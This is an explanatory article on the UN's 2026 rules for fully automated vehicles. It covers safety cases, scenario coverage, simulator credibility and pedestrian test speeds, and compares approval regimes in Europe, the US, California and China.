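A developer who sets a minimum number of tests for wheelchair users still has to persuade someone else that the number is right. Vehicle regulators have usually settled such questions by writing the tests themselves. The rules the United Nations adopted on June 24, 2026 leave most of these decisions to the manufacturer, who must then defend them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems.

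### Two treaties, two sets of rules

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted both a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, which the EU, the UK and Japan follow, an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. The 1998 Agreement harmonises only the technical content of rules, so the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, can take part. China also takes part.

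The UN Regulation is numbered 185 in the amended text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and some light four-wheelers.

As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 isn't in force in any country. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or say they won't apply it from that date.

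The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of it, and must tell WP.29 why if it decides it can't.

### An argument instead of a test sheet

The standard is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the January draft. To show this, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For a child who runs out from behind a van, the argument might need four claims:

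1. The test set includes the ways in which children can foreseeably enter the road in this ODD.
2. The simulated children move like real ones, and the simulated sensors detect them no sooner than the real sensors would.
3. The ADS avoids the collisions that a competent driver would avoid.
4. The company will find out from its cars on the road if any of this is wrong.

Excellent evidence for the third claim is worth little if the first is false.

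The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is its set of procedures for keeping the ADS safe from design to retirement. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system. An audit examines how the company works, such as whether it reruns its pedestrian tests after a software update and who may overrule a bad result. Such an audit would be relevant to Waymo's decision to accept a release with more simulated collisions in one pedestrian group.

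Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), also contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics.

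### How manufacturers must choose scenarios

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the Regulation's main paragraphs on scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading, but the quotations are useful. The manufacturer must explain how it identifies and generates scenarios, using data, expert knowledge and random methods. The scenarios must cover ordinary driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and system failures. The manufacturer must also explain how it selected the tests and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge coverage of the ODD.

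The quoted paragraphs require a target but don't set one. With the eight-factor table from the previous section, a manufacturer could report 100% coverage of pairs from 28 tests, or 15% coverage of all combinations from 10,000 tests. The second set is much better evidence, despite its lower percentage, so an assessor has to judge how coverage was measured before judging the percentage. Earlier UN guidance, quoted in the French transport ministry's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), defined coverage as "considered cases out of total cases". Nobody knows the total number of cases for pedestrian behaviour, and the Regulation asks only for "reasonable" coverage.

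An annex allows manufacturers to measure coverage both by the scenarios they include in their tests and by the abilities the ADS demonstrates. For example, if a simulated child runs out while the car is waiting at a red light, the tests have covered a running child even though the ADS has not shown that it can brake for one.

Evidence must come from virtual, track and road tests, and the assessor checks whether their combined coverage is sufficient. Road tests are required, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, though miles without a coverage argument won't be enough. Combining the three kinds of test works well for braking, because a track test can check the simulated brakes. It works less well for a child who sees the car and turns back, because the manufacturer could present evidence from all three and still rely on a single behaviour model for the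 child's reaction.

Assessors can run some confirmatory tests of their own. Under the European Commission's proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they may choose the scenarios using the system description and the claims in the safety case, and may run the tests virtually if the simulator can handle them. If the simulator belongs to the manufacturer, a fault that makes pedestrians too easy to detect will also affect the assessor's tests.

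A proposal from SAE, the engineering society (also on GlobalAutoRegs), would go further by letting an authority name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them. This would have helped in the Uber case, where an assessor could have asked why the evidence included no pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Both proposals concern the draft guidance document, which explains the rules without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. The first manufacturers to apply may therefore have to interpret the rules without final guidance.

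### Proving that a simulator is credible

UN News reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The UN and the EU had already developed such criteria for earlier rules. Regulation 171, the United Nations rule on driver assistance, has an annex of credibility principles, and the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance for ADS approvals. The shared approach looks at five properties of a simulation, which the child-and-van test can illustrate:

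| Property | A question the assessor might ask |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can the simulator represent a half-hidden child at all? |
| Accuracy | How far is the simulated stopping point from the one on the track? |
| Correctness | Does the code do what the engineers intended? |
| Usability | Do the people running it know how to set it up and read the results? |
| Fitness for purpose | Is it good enough for this ADS, in this ODD? |

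The manufacturer documents the simulator's purpose and limits, and keeps records of versions and data sources. It checks the code, varies the inputs to see which ones change the result, and compares simulated runs with physical ones. It has to state what it measures in that comparison and how much disagreement it will accept.

Validating a simulator only at low speed can hide an error. Suppose the simulated automated driving system (ADS) reacts 0.2 seconds faster than the real one, and the manufacturer accepts differences of up to 1.5 m in stopping position. The simulator passes at 20 km/h, where the error is 1.1 m, but fails at 36 km/h, where it is 2.0 m. A manufacturer that validates only at 20 km/h could then use the simulator at 36 km/h without knowing that the error exceeds the limit. An assessor should ask for paired tests at the most demanding speeds for which the safety case uses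 the simulation.

### What the guidance says about children

Several proposals for the guidance concern children. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, divides other road users into those who know the traffic rules and those, including children and animals, who can't be expected to respond predictably to rules or vehicle signals. The safety case would cover both groups and allow for the second being less predictable. This would rule out a simulation in which every child slows down for the car, but it wouldn't set how many of the simulated children should run out, or how fast.

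Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would name children and animals as examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are "under the vehicle carriage". That wording would have prompted a test for a person under the car, which nobody seems to have run before the Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco.

A proposal on the competent and careful driver, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers decide how to apply the idea, as long as they explain their approach, and does not presume that any approach is better than another. This is reasonable while the research is unsettled. But the two driver models in the older UN rule for motorways start braking about a second apart when a car cuts in, so the choice of model could easily decide whether an ADS looks competent.

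### Tests with fixed numbers

UN Regulation 157, for lane keeping on motorways, shows the older approach. When WP.29 adopted it in 2020, it covered speeds up to 60 km/h and required the system to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h and would otherwise be hit within 0.2 m of the car's centreline. Any laboratory can repeat that test, and every car that passes has met the same requirement.

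The test is also easy, because nothing hides the pedestrian and the system doesn't have to predict anything. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 60 km/h stops in 22.4 m. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.34 seconds, and a pedestrian at 5 km/h walks 1.9 m in that time. The system can therefore wait until the pedestrian is about a metre from the side of a car 1.8 m wide and still stop in time.

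EU law combines a safety assessment with specified tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from March 24, 2026. An amendment on EUR-Lex added an annex for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The general technical requirements and the assessment procedure remain in Annexes II and III.

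The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to the pedestrian and cyclist speeds in these rules. According to ETSC's *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, which cycling and pedestrian federations co-signed, an ADS in town must avoid hitting a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. If they move faster and a collision is unavoidable, the ADS only has to slow down by 20 km/h. A car at 50 km/h could then hit a running child at 30 km/h and still comply with that provision.

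According to the letter, about half of people walk or ride faster than these speeds, and the rules should use the 95th percentile instead. The German crash reconstructions by Petersson and colleagues support this objection, since pedestrians from the right averaged 7 km/h, faster than the speed in even the stricter requirement. The speeds are a minimum, though, and the safety assessment can still require more. In separate comments on the draft, ETSC also complained that the specified tests mostly involved other vehicles, although the rules allowed driving in cities.

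Consumer ratings such as Euro NCAP's also use fixed tests, which are drawn from crash records and now include some random variation. These tests rate emergency braking and driver assistance, so a five-star rating does not measure whether a car can drive itself safely around pedestrians.

Fixed tests also take a long time to change. Three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. At a November 2026 meeting in Tokyo, a UN group on emergency braking agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority and set a timeline for them, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

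### What the ISO standards ask of scenario sources

ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system mistakes a person pushing a bicycle for something else. Khan explains its basic scheme, which sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
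|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Under the standard (ISO, 2022), developers shrink area 2 by fixing or restricting the system, and area 3 by looking for scenarios they hadn't thought of. They also set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Waymo's 106 missing events moved from area 3 to area 2 when its engineers found them. Because developers have to search area 3, the standard calls for at least one source that can reveal scenarios they hadn't anticipated. Road driving and adversarial search can do this, but replaying a fixed list of known crashes can't, however long the list is.

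ISO 34502, also from 2022, gives a more specific method for choosing scenarios. It starts with what can disturb each part of the driving task. Glare or an obstruction disturbs perception, another road user's movement disturbs the plan, and a gust of wind or a slippery road disturbs control of the vehicle. The developer combines these disturbances and tests the combinations that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent driver could handle. Engineers are less likely to miss a whole type of cause this way than by collecting examples. However, the standard applies to limited-access highways, where pedestrians and cyclists are rarely present. A robotaxi developer could borrow the method but would have to add pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

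### The United States, California and China

US federal law doesn't require approval of an ADS before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which includes a test of how a complete ADS responds to a pedestrian. NHTSA instead relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and a 2026 notice describes changes to its reporting requirements that reduce the burden on companies. Simulation evidence therefore tends to reach NHTSA after something has gone wrong, as when it asked Waymo which simulations of children near schools the company had run.

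The Global Technical Regulation could change this, but only if the US adopts it. In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public whether the draft's requirements were feasible and beneficial, and whether they conflicted with existing US standards. AAMVA (2026), the association of state vehicle administrators, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

California goes further than federal law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission must also authorise paid rides. To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer describes its testing and certifies that, based on the results, it considers the vehicles safe for California's roads. The state doesn't set its own pedestrian scenarios. In April 2025 the department proposed stricter rules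 that included a safety case, which would bring California closer to the UN approach.

Since November 2023, companies in China have been able to apply for pilot approvals, which require testing before the vehicles may use designated public roads. China is also writing a national regulation. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that this regulation built on the draft Global Technical Regulation but added further and more detailed provisions. China may therefore end up with more fixed requirements than Europe, even though both start from the same text.

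### Can a shared database make scenarios more trustworthy?

If a manufacturer's own scenarios are suspect, testers can use scenarios from a collection that no single manufacturer controls. The best-known is Safety Pool, which is run from the University of Warwick in England and has over 250,000 scenarios. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, has evaluated it.

The total of 250,000 is less informative than it looks, because 25 logical scenarios like the one with the child and the van would produce it if each had 10,000 concrete versions. A regulator would learn more from the number of distinct pedestrian behaviours and from how many entries came from real events.

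Checking entries is also harder than collecting them. Software can confirm that a file has the right format, runs, and has tags that match its contents, and it can flag a pedestrian who accelerates impossibly fast. But a reviewer needs to know where an entry came from to judge whether it represents something people do, and needs exposure data to determine how often they do it. A database that mixes reconstructed crashes with the output of adversarial searches should at least label each entry as one or the other.

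SUNRISE, an EU-funded project, worked on connecting existing scenario databases so that a tester can search several at once. The data stay with their owners, which should make companies more willing to share, but the databases have to describe scenarios in compatible ways. The way a scenario is described can affect the result of a test. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, which SUNRISE funded, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) studied the three kinds of motorway conflict for which Regulation 157 has driver models. They compared simulations of recorded events with simulations of the same events reduced to a few parameters, and found that the choice of parameters could change which collisions counted as preventable.

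Their conflicts involved only vehicles, but a pedestrian's movement can be oversimplified in more ways. Suppose a pedestrian walks 1 m at 1.4 m/s, hesitates for a second, and walks another metre. If the database stores only the average speed, the simulation will show someone walking steadily at 0.8 m/s. The start, end and duration are all correct, but without the pause, the ADS no longer has to decide whether the pedestrian is giving way.

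### Should regulators keep some tests secret?

A manufacturer can't tune its ADS to tests it has never seen. If an authority drew 60 tests at random from a hidden collection and the ADS passed them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate across that collection below about 5%, with 95% confidence. That estimate would not apply to behaviour missing from the collection.

Simulated tests are hard to keep secret. The authority has to run the manufacturer's software, and if it does so on the manufacturer's simulator, the manufacturer can see the tests. When an ADS fails, the authority also has to explain why, which reveals the tests it failed. Under the SAE proposal for Regulation 185, the authority would instead tell the manufacturer which scenarios are missing and agree with it on how to test them. Euro NCAP's random variations are a workable compromise, because manufacturers know the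 ranges but not the values the laboratory will use.

### Whose scenarios should decide?

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed set of tests can suit both a truck on a motorway and a robotaxi outside a school. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, praises the new rules in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) for not favouring particular technologies or uses. There is also good evidence that fixed tests can mislead. In simulation, Sui and colleagues' braking system avoided a crash in all 14 of China's official test scenarios, but it avoided fewer than half of the real crashes.

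The objection to safety cases is that they depend on the company that benefits from them. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, the simulator, the reference driver and the coverage target, and an assessor with less data and fewer engineers has to find what is missing. CLEPA says that its technical experts helped to design the framework. Waymo's review shows that gaps can occur without bad faith, because a careful developer with every reason to find them still missed a quarter of the simulated collisions in its sample. Safety cases are also hard to compare. If two robotaxi operators won approval for the same streets, one with thousands of tests involving running children and the other with a few dozen, parents would have no way of knowing about the difference.

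These are arguments against relying on either method alone. A public set of pedestrian and cyclist tests, with realistic speeds and randomly chosen parameter values, would hold every ADS to the same minimum standard and let outsiders compare results. The safety case would then have to cover whatever is particular to the vehicle and the streets it uses. France has taken a step in this direction by publishing a list of functional scenarios (DGITM, 2025), which describes the situations in words without setting numerical values. The EU similarly combines specified tests with a safety assessment, although the pedestrians in its tests walk too slowly.

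The details of Regulation 185 may still change. A new UN working group is due to first meet in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026. Its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes how to assess the competent and careful driver and what to do about end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving. Such systems are harder to assess because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to inspect, and more of the safety case has to rest on the scenarios.
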